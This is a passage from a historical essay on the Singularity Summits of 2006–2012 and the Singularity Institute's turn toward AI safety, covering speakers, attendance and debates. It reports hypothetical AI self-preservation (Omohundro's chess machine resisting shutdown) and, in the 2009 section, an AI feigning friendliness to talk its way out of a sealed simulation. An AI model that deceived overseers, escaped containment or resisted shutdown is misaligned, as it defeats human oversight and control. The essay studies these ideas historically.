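# The Singularity Summits of 2006–2012 and their influence on AI alignment research

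## The Singularity Institute and its seven summits

The Singularity Summits were seven annual public conferences on artificial intelligence and other future technology, held in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York from 2006 to 2012. A small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (the Singularity Institute), ran them, the first one together with Stanford University. The nonprofit has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013. The speakers included inventors, neuroscientists, philosophers, investors and novelists, as well as several people who later mattered to alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

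Some speakers wanted machines smarter than people as soon as possible, and some thought such machines might kill everyone. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, told the reporter for The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* at the 2010 summit that either robots were going to kill you and everyone you love, or you were going to live forever.

### The vocabulary

The word "singularity" never had one agreed meaning, even among the people who organised conferences about it. Roughly, it means a supposed future point at which machines smarter than people change the world faster than people can foresee. The institute's early definition, which a blogger copied into *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), was broader because it included smarter-than-human intelligence reached by enhancing brains or linking them to computers, as well as by building AI. The name comes from an analogy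 with black holes. Physicists' models break down at the centre of a black hole, and on this view our models of the future break down once it contains minds smarter than ours.

Most of what speakers said on the subject drew on three writers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a still better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The Slashdot user runamock quoted the passage in *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit*, a post announcing the 2007 conference. In a 1993 paper for NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of such minds a "Singularity" and expected "a throwing away of all the previous rules". The organisers quoted those words in *The Singularity Summit* (2010), their press release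 for the fifth summit. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the exponential improvement of information technology and predicted that the Singularity would come before 2050, with people merging with their machines instead of losing to them.

At the 2007 summit Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, sorted these views into three schools. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported the scheme for the magazine *Reason*. Vinge's followers hold that nobody can predict what follows the event, Kurzweil's that progress accelerates along a curve, and Good's that applying intelligence to improving intelligence is self-reinforcing. Yudkowsky thought that the three support one another without requiring one another, but they suggest rather different responses. If Kurzweil is right, the change arrives more or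 less on schedule and people become part of it. If Vinge is right, planning is nearly hopeless. Good's view is the only one in which a great deal depends on the goals of the first self-improving machine, and it gave the Singularity Institute something to work on. Speakers who expected the intelligence explosion to happen too fast for people to react called it a "hard takeoff".

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do most intellectual work that people can do, as opposed to one built for a single task. Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who spoke at most of the summits, told The Independent that it should also solve problems its programmers had never thought of. Friendly AI was the institute's term for an AI whose goals stay good for people even as it improves itself. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The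 philosopher Nick Bostrom spoke about AI as such a risk at the first summit. Transhumanism, which the philosopher and futurist Max More described to The Independent as "humanism on steroids", is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death.

### From building an AI to making one safe

The institute began as a project to build AI rather than as a safety organisation in the present sense. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That January, his long strategy document *The Plan to Singularity* had proposed a new programming language called Flare, an AI architecture to go with it, and an institute to serve as the "administrative backbone". Within weeks of the founding he marked large parts of the plan obsolete, but he still intended to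 build the AI. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, he gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands and rewrites itself. His announcement, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, also mentioned that the institute was starting to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". Work on Flare began that summer, and the institute cancelled it in 2003.

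In the same years Yudkowsky changed his mind about what such a machine would do. He had hoped that a mind much smarter than ours would also work out what is right and act on it. Timelines places his "naturalistic awakening", as he later called it, somewhere between 2000 and 2003, and describes it as the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. A machine that rewrites itself to pursue its goals more effectively has no obvious reason to replace those goals with ours. Once Yudkowsky accepted this, he no longer thought that building a seed AI quickly would serve humanity. Somebody first had to work out what goals the machine should have and how to preserve them through every round of self-improvement.

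The change is hard to date from the institute's vocabulary, because the word "Friendly" was there nearly from the start. American charities state a "primary exempt purpose" on Form 990, their annual tax filing, and Timelines has collected the institute's wording. For 2000 to 2006 it was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which makes building an AI the goal and uses "Friendly" only to describe the kind of AI.

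In 2007 the institute's purpose became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, support research, and "foster the creation of a research community" around AGI and Friendly AI. In 2010 this changed to developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, fostering a community focused on *safe* AGI, and otherwise raising the odds of humanity surviving its future technology. The focus moved from building AGI to developing theory and a community, and survival became a separate goal, though the new wording still allowed for building a system. The 2010 text stayed in use through the last summit.

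The wording of a tax form is weak evidence of what people worked on. Staffing may explain some of the changes. Goertzel, who was openly trying to build AGI, became the institute's director of research in 2007, the year a community for AGI entered the mission, and stepped down in 2010, the year "safe" was added before "AGI". The forms also lagged behind what the institute told the public. In its April 2006 press release for the first summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to a mailing list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, the institute already described itself as fostering a community of gifted researchers. Its main goal there was to "ensure the creation of beneficial AI", with no promise to create it itself, while in its tax filings it still described itself as building the AI.

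### The people

Seven people recur in the history of the summits. Yudkowsky, the institute's research fellow and main theorist, spoke at five of the seven summits. Kurzweil, who had made his name with a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer, appeared at every one, by video link in 2007. Peter Thiel, the PayPal cofounder and hedge-fund manager, donated to the institute and appeared on stage at four summits.

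Tyler Emerson was executive director from March 2004 to early 2009, a period that included the first three summits. Vassar succeeded him as head of the organisation, with the title of president, and left in 2012 to found a medical advice company. Anna Salamon, a staff researcher, gave two talks at the 2009 summit, including one on how to shape an intelligence explosion. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by that November.

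Who started the summits is slightly contested. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute's archive page for the conference, credits the institute, Kurzweil and Thiel. Emerson claimed the idea for himself in the 2007 press release, arguing that only a small group of scientists knew the central issues, "which is why I have created the summit". When the Fight Aging! blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* named the institute as the main force behind the first summit, Emerson wrote in to correct the record. The formal host was Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, and the institute was one of six co-sponsors, along with Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and a student transhumanist club.

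### The seven summits

The dates below follow Timelines and the speakers follow MIRI. The attendance column is much less solid than it looks.

| Date | City | Approximate attendance | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | 1,800 | Ray Kurzweil, Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | 600 to 1,000 | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
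| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | 500 | Vernor Vinge, Justin Rattner, Esther Dyson, Ray Kurzweil |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | over 800 | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Anna Salamon, Peter Thiel |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | at most about 1,100 (seats in the room) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi, Ray Kurzweil |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | 800 to 1,000 (organisers' usual figure) | Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark, Peter Thiel, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
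| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | 800 to 1,000 (organisers' usual figure) | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Vernor Vinge, Luke Muehlhauser |

The 2006 attendance figure comes from a publicist for the event, whose claim of "1,800+ seats filled" and another 1,000 people on the waiting list appears in Fight Aging!'s *Roundup on the Singularity Summit at Stanford*. An event listing by michaelroyames (2006) put the seating limit at about 1,800, so the publicist was describing a full hall. Actual attendance may well have been lower, because admission was free and people who reserve free seats do not always turn up.

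Attendance estimates for 2007 differ considerably. Bailey, reporting from the hall, put the crowd at "600 or so". Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, put it at about 1,000, but he was both a speaker and an adviser to the institute. His figure has some outside support. Emerson (2007) announced a ticket price of $50 in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, and a commenter at Overcoming Bias (2008) put the ticket income at $50,000, which implies 1,000 tickets. Both attendance figures could be right if many buyers came for only part of the weekend.

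For the 2008 summit, held in a small theatre in San Jose, Klein (2008) set a limit of 500 attendees in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that the event sold out. Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people at the next summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. In three years, the summit had changed from a free one-day event at a university to something closer to an industry conference.

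Attendance records after that are sparse. Lifeboat Foundation (2010) advertised a ballroom with 1,100 seats for the 2010 summit, which gives only an upper limit on attendance. The only figures for the last two summits are the organisers' round numbers for a typical year, "about 1,000" in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) and "over 800" on MIRI's archive page.

*SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's analysis of the institute's tax filings, reports that the 2010 summit was supposedly the largest so far. This conflicts with the other figures, because the 2010 room held 1,100 people and the publicist put the 2006 audience at 1,800. The claim may have left out 2006, when Stanford was the formal host, or the publicist may have overstated attendance that year. The analysis also says the summits were free until 2008, which Emerson's $50 tickets rule out, so it is not the best guide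 to the early years.

### What would count as influence

*SIAI*, a donor's analysis, viewed the summits favorably, citing growing audiences, coverage in *Time* and the *Guardian*, and a financial surplus in 2010. It also acknowledged the main difficulty in assessing them: most benefits of a conference arrive "downstream of the actual event". Attendance and press coverage show that people heard about the singularity, but not whether anyone then did different research.

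The summits' influence on ideas is hard to trace because the important ideas were older than the conferences. Good's argument was 41 years old when the first summit opened, and Yudkowsky had been publishing on Friendly AI since 2001. Anyone who came across these ideas in 2009 could have found them on a mailing list or on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky started that year. An idea's appearance at a summit and later in a research paper is therefore poor evidence that the summit contributed much to the paper. A paper that grew out of a particular talk is better evidence, especially if people who were not already in the institute's circle later used it.

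Selection makes it hard to tell how much the summits influenced people. The organisers invited speakers who already had something to say about the future of AI, and much of the audience had paid to hear them. A speaker who later founded an AI company or a safety group might have done so anyway. Famous speakers did not necessarily agree with the institute either. According to GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator that interviewed the institute's staff, speakers rarely endorsed the institute's mission. Better evidence would be a record of somebody's views or plans before and after a summit, preferably made at the time, since people tend to exaggerate turning points in hindsight.

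Thiel was already matching donations to the institute and had joined its board of advisors before the first summit, so the summits cannot have prompted his initial support, though they may have kept him interested.

The summits' influence on alignment research is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the institute had kept its website, mailing lists and theorist but never held a summit. Estimating it requires evidence about which papers, careers, companies and grants in the field would be missing or would have come years later.

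## Hopes and fears at Stanford in 2006 and New York in 2009

Two of the seven summits, a day at Stanford in May 2006 and a weekend in New York in October 2009, show how speakers mixed hope with alarm and how differently audiences reacted. The announcement of the Stanford event also started an argument on a blog about why people who expected the Singularity to go badly were trying to speed it up, and the answer was remembered longer than most of the talks.

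### Stanford, 13 May 2006

The organisers advertised disagreement about the Singularity. In the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded, Todd Davies, associate director of the Stanford programme hosting the event, said that some people "work to hasten" the Singularity's arrival, while others regard it as unlikely, "or even dangerous and undesirable". Each speaker had a question to address. Kurzweil's was whether the takeoff would be gradual or rapid and how people would stay in control, Bostrom's was whether superintelligence could reduce existential risks, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. The novelist Cory Doctorow's was whether our technology would serve us or control us. Thiel and Emerson moderated. The six co-sponsors included United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and MINE, a San Francisco design studio.

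Kurzweil gave the keynote. Dick Lepre, a writer on macroeconomics who reported the day for Daily Kos, reduced the argument to three premises: brain scanning will show how the brain works within about 20 years, computing power will keep growing as predicted by Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), and AI theory and software will keep improving. The argument concludes that these advances will produce a machine that thinks as well as a person and more than a billion times faster. Kurzweil answered people who doubted the dates by citing the Human Genome Project. By Lepre's admittedly rough recollection, the project was 1% finished halfway through its planned 15 years and completed the other 99% in the next five.

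According to reports that Fight Aging! collected after the event, Kurzweil promised an end to hunger, pollution and most illness, and predicted that within 15 years medicine would add a year to life expectancy every year. This had not happened by 2021, when the 15 years ended.

Kurzweil had already addressed the control of AI in *The Singularity Is Near*. He thought that no purely technical safeguard could hold, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser one devises. He took comfort in expecting that AI would exist inside our own bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard quoted this answer in a message he circulated three days before the summit. *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI* (Hibbard, 2006) was mainly a complaint about the choice of speakers, but it also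 replied to Kurzweil that the values of some humans have caused other humans a great deal of misery. A few people with vastly enhanced minds and ordinary competitive instincts might create a society that nearly everyone else would hate. Hibbard's objection seems right, since merging with machines is reassuring only if the people who merge first are kind.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, spoke second. According to a blogger's summary of the talk in Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, he doubted the short timescales and the talk of immortality, but he also worried that mainstream scientists neither took the core ideas seriously nor argued seriously against them. *Is the singularity near?* (2006), an attendee's account in Science and Reason, considered his best point to be that the subject needed "much more rigorous discussion". It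 found little science in the other talks, except for the one by Sebastian Thrun, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, who hardly mentioned the Singularity and talked about Stanley, the driverless car with which his team had won a desert race the year before. Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology pioneer, looked bored and did not come back after lunch.

Both accounts of Hofstadter's talk are short and give little detail about his reasoning. Still, it was fair to bring the complaint to the institute, because in 2006 there was very little technical work on the dangers of AI for a sceptical scientist to read and try to refute.

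Bill McKibben, the environmental writer, was due to give a talk called "Being good enough" from Maine, appearing as a life-size 3D image. According to a live blogger quoted by Fight Aging!, he said that people should aim to live rather than to live forever, and that they are less happy than they were 50 years ago although technologists keep offering them more. The blogger called this a straw man, since most futurists he knew also cared about living now. McKibben made a similar case in a passage that Synthetic Zero later posted in *@billmckibben vs the Cult of the Singularity* (2015). He was discussing the geneticist Lee Silver, who had imagined immortal descendants spending their lives on questions such as why there is something rather than nothing. McKibben found such questions "profoundly uninteresting" compared with asking other people how they feel and whether they need a hand.

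This objection would stand even if everything Kurzweil promised came true and machines never turned against us, so research on safe AI could not answer it.

Bostrom's objection was of a completely different kind. He was in favour of the future Kurzweil described and thought we might well not reach it. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) preserves the talk nearly whole. He sorted risks by how many people they affect, how badly, and how probably. A stolen car is a personal risk and a person can recover from it. At the far corner of his diagram sat existential risks, which affect every future generation and allow no recovery. Bostrom divided these into four groups:

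- "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. His examples included nuclear war, engineered diseases and a "badly programmed superintelligence", which he thought easier to imagine with a very rapid takeoff but possible with a slower one.
- In a "crunch", humanity survives but loses for good its chance of developing into something better, for instance because a misguided world government stops technological progress.
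- In a "shriek", we get only a narrow and poor version of what was possible. A flawed superintelligence could bring this about, and so could a single uploaded human mind that improves itself and takes over.
- A "whimper" is a flourishing civilisation that slowly evolves away from everything it once valued.

Under this scheme, a permanent halt to technology is a catastrophe in the same class as extinction. Bostrom could therefore share both Kurzweil's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears without contradiction, and he would have had to classify McKibben's preferred future as a crunch if it lasted forever.

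Bostrom cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of a 30% risk over 500 years, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% over a century and his own earlier figure of 25%, but said they were all "really grabbed from a hat". He also noted a selection effect, since the people who write books about the risk are the ones who think it is high. But he argued that even a risk of 1% or 2% would deserve attention given what was at stake. To show why the risk got so little, he described an experiment in which people said what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. They offered $80 on average for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

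He said the "philanthropists in attendance here today" should keep that result in mind, because reducing existential risk by even the tiniest amount might be worth more than anything else they could do. He was far less sure what they should pay for. Friendly AI research came last in a list that also included disease surveillance and mapping asteroids, and he warned that ideas that seem good for reducing the risk sometimes increase it.

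*The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), from Documenting the Coming Singularity, summarised Yudkowsky's talk and its abstract. The talk dealt only with AI. Yudkowsky wanted the audience to picture intelligence on a scale that starts with the simplest animals, instead of the usual scale from stupid humans to clever ones. All humans occupy a small stretch near the top of what has existed so far, so a machine as intelligent as the dullest person has only a little way to go to match the brightest, and there is no reason for it to stop there. An AI with access to its own source code could then redesign itself repeatedly, in the cycle Good described. He concluded that it was "the responsibility of this generation to shape the intelligence explosion". Before the event he had told the San Francisco Chronicle, in a preview that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, that the result could be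 "very, very good if we get it right", and just as bad if we do not.

We have only impressions of the audience, but two bloggers' accounts agree. Lepre was "stunned by the reactionary attitude of many of the speakers and the audience". Another blogger, in a summary that Fight Aging! quoted, was surprised that the loudest applause in an auditorium in the middle of Silicon Valley went to "those with the most reactionary views". Both men were keen on the technology and used "reactionary" to describe anyone who was not. Lepre granted that he might be a bit unfair, and added that the whole thing was worth trying as long as the risk of disaster was "minuscule", though one speaker that day had put the risk at 25%.

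The Stanford audience seems to have included many people who disliked the idea of the Singularity, which fits an event with free admission and plenty of local publicity. Their dislike does not mean that Bostrom or Yudkowsky had persuaded them, since McKibben's unease about technology in general was much more familiar in 2006 than the idea that a badly programmed AI might end the human race.

### The case for building it first

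Five weeks before the summit, the life-extension blog Fight Aging! had announced it and quoted Kurzweil's statement that the coming epoch would be neither utopian nor dystopian. A reader called Kip Werking objected in the comments that the epoch would almost certainly be one or the other, and that the institute's members seemed far too confident that it would be a utopia.

Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist who defended the institute's circle, was baffled. He said everyone he knew there was "horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster", and that they spent much of their time arguing that it was more likely to go wrong than right. Werking replied that this was even stranger, because people who dreaded the Singularity were devoting a tremendous amount of energy to accelerating it. He acknowledged the standard explanation that the sooner a group that cares about Friendly AI gets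 there, the less likely it is that a group that doesn't care will get there first. But he asked why they would hasten something that was probably going to be a disaster.

Emerson, the institute's executive director, then said that optimism about the Singularity was "foreign as all hell" to him, and called it absurd to say that the institute was obsessed with making the dreadful event happen. He said the institute intended to find out first whether Friendly AI was a workable way to make an intelligence explosion go acceptably, and to build one only if the research showed that it was.

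Werking quoted the institute's website. One page included the question "Why is the Singularity worth doing?" and a call for a movement the size of environmentalism. According to another sentence, the institute's mission was partly "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" so that people would enjoy its benefits sooner. Neither statement was conditional. Emerson conceded that the quotations had given Werking a wrong impression, and explained that some of the site was four or five years out of date. The institute had changed its view of the danger without removing the old text, which would date from 2001 or 2002, when Yudkowsky had only begun to change his mind about what a superintelligence would do.

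Emerson was not confident that the intelligence explosion would go well or that it would go badly, but he thought it more likely to go badly. "I dislike this answer," he wrote. He trusted Werking to accept that self-improving AI was an engineering problem that somebody would probably solve some day.

Nobody in the exchange set the argument out in steps, but it needs roughly these:

1. Somebody will eventually build an AI that improves itself, whatever careful people do.
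2. The goals of the first such AI will largely decide how things turn out for everyone.
3. A group that ignores the problem will probably build one whose goals are disastrous for people.
4. A group that takes the problem seriously has a better chance, though perhaps still a poor one.
5. By starting early and working hard, the careful group can make itself more likely to be first, without becoming less careful and without hurrying its rivals.

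Therefore careful people should try to build it first.

The institute's gloom was consistent with its activism, though Werking suspected a contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 40% if the careful group is first and 10% if anyone else is. If the careful group has a 10% chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 13%. If hard work raises its chance of being first to 30%, the overall chance rises to 19%. Disaster remains by far the most likely result, but the work is still worth doing. The argument depends on careful builders having better odds of a good outcome than careless ones, and someone as pessimistic as Anissimov can believe that they do.

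The fifth premise is the weak one. If hurrying makes the careful group cut corners, so that its own chance of success drops from 40% to 20% while the other numbers stay the same, the overall chance falls back to 13%, no better than without the effort. If the race also makes the other groups sloppier, or draws in new ones that became interested only after hearing how important the subject was, everyone ends up worse off than before. Bostrom's warning about good ideas that increase risk applies here. Neither Emerson nor Anissimov gave any reason to think that hurrying would not have these effects.

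Werking had also asked why the institute did not try to delay the Singularity, "even for a day". None of the premises rules out a delay. If each extra year of research improves the odds, slowing down careless developers may do as much good as outrunning them. The obvious reply in 2006 was that a small charity could not slow anybody down. Governments might have, and Hibbard wanted them to, backed by a mass movement like the one for consumer safety. He thought Yudkowsky had only contempt for regulation and that the institute meant to create a friendly AI that would "take over the world before governments have time to react". Hibbard was a critic, and Emerson's conditional version is much milder. But Emerson did not say what the institute would do if its research showed that Friendly AI could not work, in which case, by his own account, somebody else would probably build the unfriendly kind.

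Werking's last argument was his worst. He said he did nothing about the Singularity for the same reason he did not vote, which was that one vote never decides a presidential election. He added that it would be different if he were Bill Gates. But tens of millions of people vote, while in 2006 the people working on Friendly AI were, in the website's phrase, "a tiny handful", so one more competent person would have been a noticeable addition. Bostrom's remarks to the philanthropists at Stanford a month later amounted to a reply on the general point, since a very small reduction in a very large risk can be worth a great deal.

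The argument has another weakness, which did not come up. It provides no way to identify the careful people, so any group can claim to be careful. Two groups that each consider the other reckless will both conclude that they must win, and will race each other. This stopped being hypothetical once people began founding companies on versions of the argument, as DeepMind's founders did.

### New York, 3–4 October 2009

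By 2009 the institute was emphasizing the danger first. Anna Salamon, its researcher, opened the New York summit by arguing that intelligence can transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us, and that a controlled one "could save us", according to a transcript of the talk. Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) reported why an uncontrolled explosion would be deadly: an AI whose goals differ from ours would compete with us for resources, and we would lose to something vastly smarter. Getting the goals right would take more care than looking after nuclear weapons. Ronald Bailey, who had also covered the 2007 summit, wrote in Reason's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Friendly?* that Salamon compared controlling an explosion already under way to putting a leash on an exploding atomic bomb. Vassar told Forbes that people after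 the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world".

Many of the other speakers wanted to help bring about the Singularity. The neuroscientist Randal Koene wanted work to start at once on whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular person's brain into software. The engineer Itamar Arel argued that AGI was perhaps ten years away. When he asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed, according to Khan's *Singularity Summit 2009*, a review of nearly every talk.

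Some disagreements were substantial. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the software Mathematica, expected AI to come from searching through all possible programs, and he was not worried about it. According to Andy Ross's digest *Singularity Summit 2009*, which reprints edited press reports, the reasoning was that such a program exists only to find new knowledge, and killing us would not help it do that. Salamon had already answered this argument in her opening talk, saying that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal might still get rid of us because our matter is not arranged in the way that best serves the goal.

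The philosopher David Chalmers proposed letting AI evolve inside a sealed simulated world and releasing it only if it turned out to be friendly. Kurzweil, the weekend's most famous optimist, replied with one of its more frightening arguments, that the seal could not hold. To find out whether the AI was friendly, people would have to look inside, and an AI much smarter than they were would notice them and talk its way out. It could also pretend to be friendly until it was free.

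On the second day, Thiel asked the audience about its fears by listing seven scenarios and calling for a show of hands. Bailey and a blogger for The New Atlantis, a journal much less friendly to the proceedings, recorded what they saw.

| Scenario | The New Atlantis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robots kill us all (the "Skynet" scenario, after the *Terminator* films) | 10% | 5% |
| Runaway biotechnology or bioterrorism | 30% | 30% |
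| Self-copying nanomachines eat all organic matter | not recorded | 5% |
| A war in the Middle East, made worse by new technology or nuclear weapons | 20% | 25% |
| A totalitarian state | 15% | 10% |
| Runaway global warming | not recorded | 5% |
| The Singularity takes too long to happen | 30% | 30% |

These figures are guesses by two people looking around a crowded hall. Bailey's add up to 110%, and the New Atlantis blogger's reach 105% even with two scenarios missing, so either some people voted more than once or both observers overestimated. Bailey recalled Thiel asking what people were *most* worried about, while the blogger recalled him asking only what they were worried about. But both observers estimated that more people feared the Singularity would come too late than feared machines would kill everyone, by a factor of between three and six. The audience had heard Salamon's warning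 the day before.

The vote does not establish that 90% or 95% of the audience thought AI was safe. Thiel's wording brought to mind killer robots from a film, whereas Salamon worried about a machine that would use people's atoms without being hostile to them. Somebody who accepted her argument could still have thought a plague or a war more likely in the next decade. The last option also drew laughter and applause, so some people probably raised their hands as a joke. Others may have been serious, since anyone who hoped that the Singularity would cure ageing had reason to fear a delay.

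Thiel told the audience that a Singularity that takes too long was perhaps the most dangerous scenario. His reasons were economic, beginning with American real wages, which had not risen since 1973. He saw all credit as a claim on future growth and took the previous year's financial crisis as a sign that the growth had not arrived, so he considered it more a technology crisis than a housing crisis. By Bailey's account, he said that without much faster progress, Americans might have to save 40% of their incomes and work until they were 80. When the New Atlantis blogger asked what would happen once growth reached its limits, Thiel said that we would have to deal with that then, and the audience grew restless with the questioner.

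Thiel wanted a "good" Singularity. The argument from wages and credit is a reason to want technology to move faster, but it doesn't address whether a faster Singularity is less likely to be a good one. The institute's 2006 argument was about who should reach the Singularity first, while Thiel's was about when. The two are compatible only if getting there faster does not make it less safe, which is again the fifth premise. Thiel was one of the institute's chief donors at this point, though he later changed his mind about it.

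Investors made up a visible part of the crowd. In *Machine Intelligence*, the Forbes report on the weekend, Myers (2009) describes meeting two hedge-fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the Singularity vital to their long-term investments. The investors on stage were less enthusiastic. The New Atlantis (2009) blogged about a panel of venture capitalists, one of whom gave the impression that the Singularity hardly affected his decisions because he did not look much more than ten years ahead. Thiel thought it was a good time to invest in biotechnology. When an annoyed audience member asked why nobody had mentioned investing in AI, Thiel did not seem enthusiastic about the idea. A reader of the blog wondered whether he was afraid of what AI companies might build, but the blogger thought he had been making a broader economic point.

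Khan, a science blogger who knew many of the people there, gives the best account of the rest of the audience. He estimated that a substantial minority were specialists, another substantial minority had no technical background, and the largest group were technically minded people from other fields. He went mostly to socialise, and judged from the crowd in the coffee room that many others did too. Koski (2009), in *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone*, counted "wealthy eccentrics" among the intellectuals, scientists and entrepreneurs, and heard a "friend" of the institute ask for donations near the end.

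Some of the speakers knew little about the subject. One of them, the chemist Nadrian Seeman, told Koski that he had hardly heard of the Singularity and was not sure why the organisers had invited him. The New Atlantis (2009) complained that many speakers on the first day seemed to be giving old talks with a few remarks about the Singularity added at the beginning and end. Hofstadter's complaint of 2006 still held outside the summit. Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who did not attend, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity and that "we don't think about it."

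The applause in New York went to different people than it had at Stanford. Kurzweil got a standing ovation, and Thiel drew the longest queue of questioners the New Atlantis blogger had seen. Yudkowsky was received less warmly. On a closing panel about changing the world, he said that once he had realised there was a problem, it never occurred to him not to save the world. The New Atlantis (2009) reported "very scattered laughter and applause" and described the audience as uncomfortable with him, though the blogger plainly disliked Yudkowsky and may have projected his own discomfort onto the audience. The ticket price of $498 probably explains much of the difference between the two crowds, because few people who share McKibben's opinion of immortality would pay that much for a weekend of talks about it.

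Listeners who took the institute's researchers seriously did not always draw the conclusion the researchers wanted. Yudkowsky's talk in New York was about the biases that make people misjudge enormous risks, and Salamon ended the conference by calculating how much it is worth to think carefully before acting. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* praised Salamon's talk and took from both talks the point that humans make dumb decisions. It called this one of the best arguments its author had heard for developing AI as fast as possible and using it without delay, because a machine would not have to be very clever to decide better than we do.

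## The 2007 arguments about self-improving AI

Two talks at the 2007 summit in San Francisco were directly relevant to later alignment research. Yudkowsky distinguished three ideas that people were calling "the Singularity". Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build a self-improving AI, argued that almost any capable machine, even one made to play chess, would have reason to stop people from switching it off. Philosophers were still debating this claim in 2026.

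### Three meanings of one word

Yudkowsky set out his three schools in writing the same month, on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a mild version, which he called the core claim, and a bold version, which he called the strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than we intuitively expect | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive |
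| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could predict what they will do, so we can predict nothing |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, so intelligence surges until it meets physical limits |

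The core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose somebody extends Moore's law to predict the computers of 2099, and machines smarter than people arrive before then. Vinge's strong claim implies that the prediction is worthless, because people can't predict what smarter minds will do. Good's implies that it is far too low, because the designers of new chips would by then think at the speed of chips. Bailey reported Yudkowsky's example of a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Good's and Vinge's strong claims also contradict each other, because saying that smarter minds will make themselves smarter still is already a prediction about them.

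Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people combined the three meanings of "Singularity" into "Singularity paste". He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, which he called apocalyptism, in which the Singularity is a belief among crazy nerds that something huge but unspecified is about to happen.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned the first school at the same summit. According to Bailey, he pointed out that world economic output had grown at a steady 1.6% a year over the past century, and that life expectancy wasn't accelerating either. Kurzweil replied that he was mainly talking about information technology, and that output figures miss improvements in quality. An Apple II cost $2,275 in 1977, and a vastly better iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. This is a good reply about computers, but it narrows the school's claim, and people who hoped for an end to ageing needed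 acceleration in medicine too.

### Omohundro's chess machine

Safety research makes sense only if Vinge's strong claim is false. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that self-improvement makes machines more alike, though he granted that a machine that keeps rewriting itself sounds unpredictable. We can predict that a chess master's next move will help the master win, even though we can't predict the move itself.

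Omohundro took his model of a rational agent from the economics that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. It keeps the two apart. For each available action *a* it works out the expected utility

EU(*a*) = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

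and takes the action with the highest total. For a chess machine, U might be the number of games it wins over its whole future.

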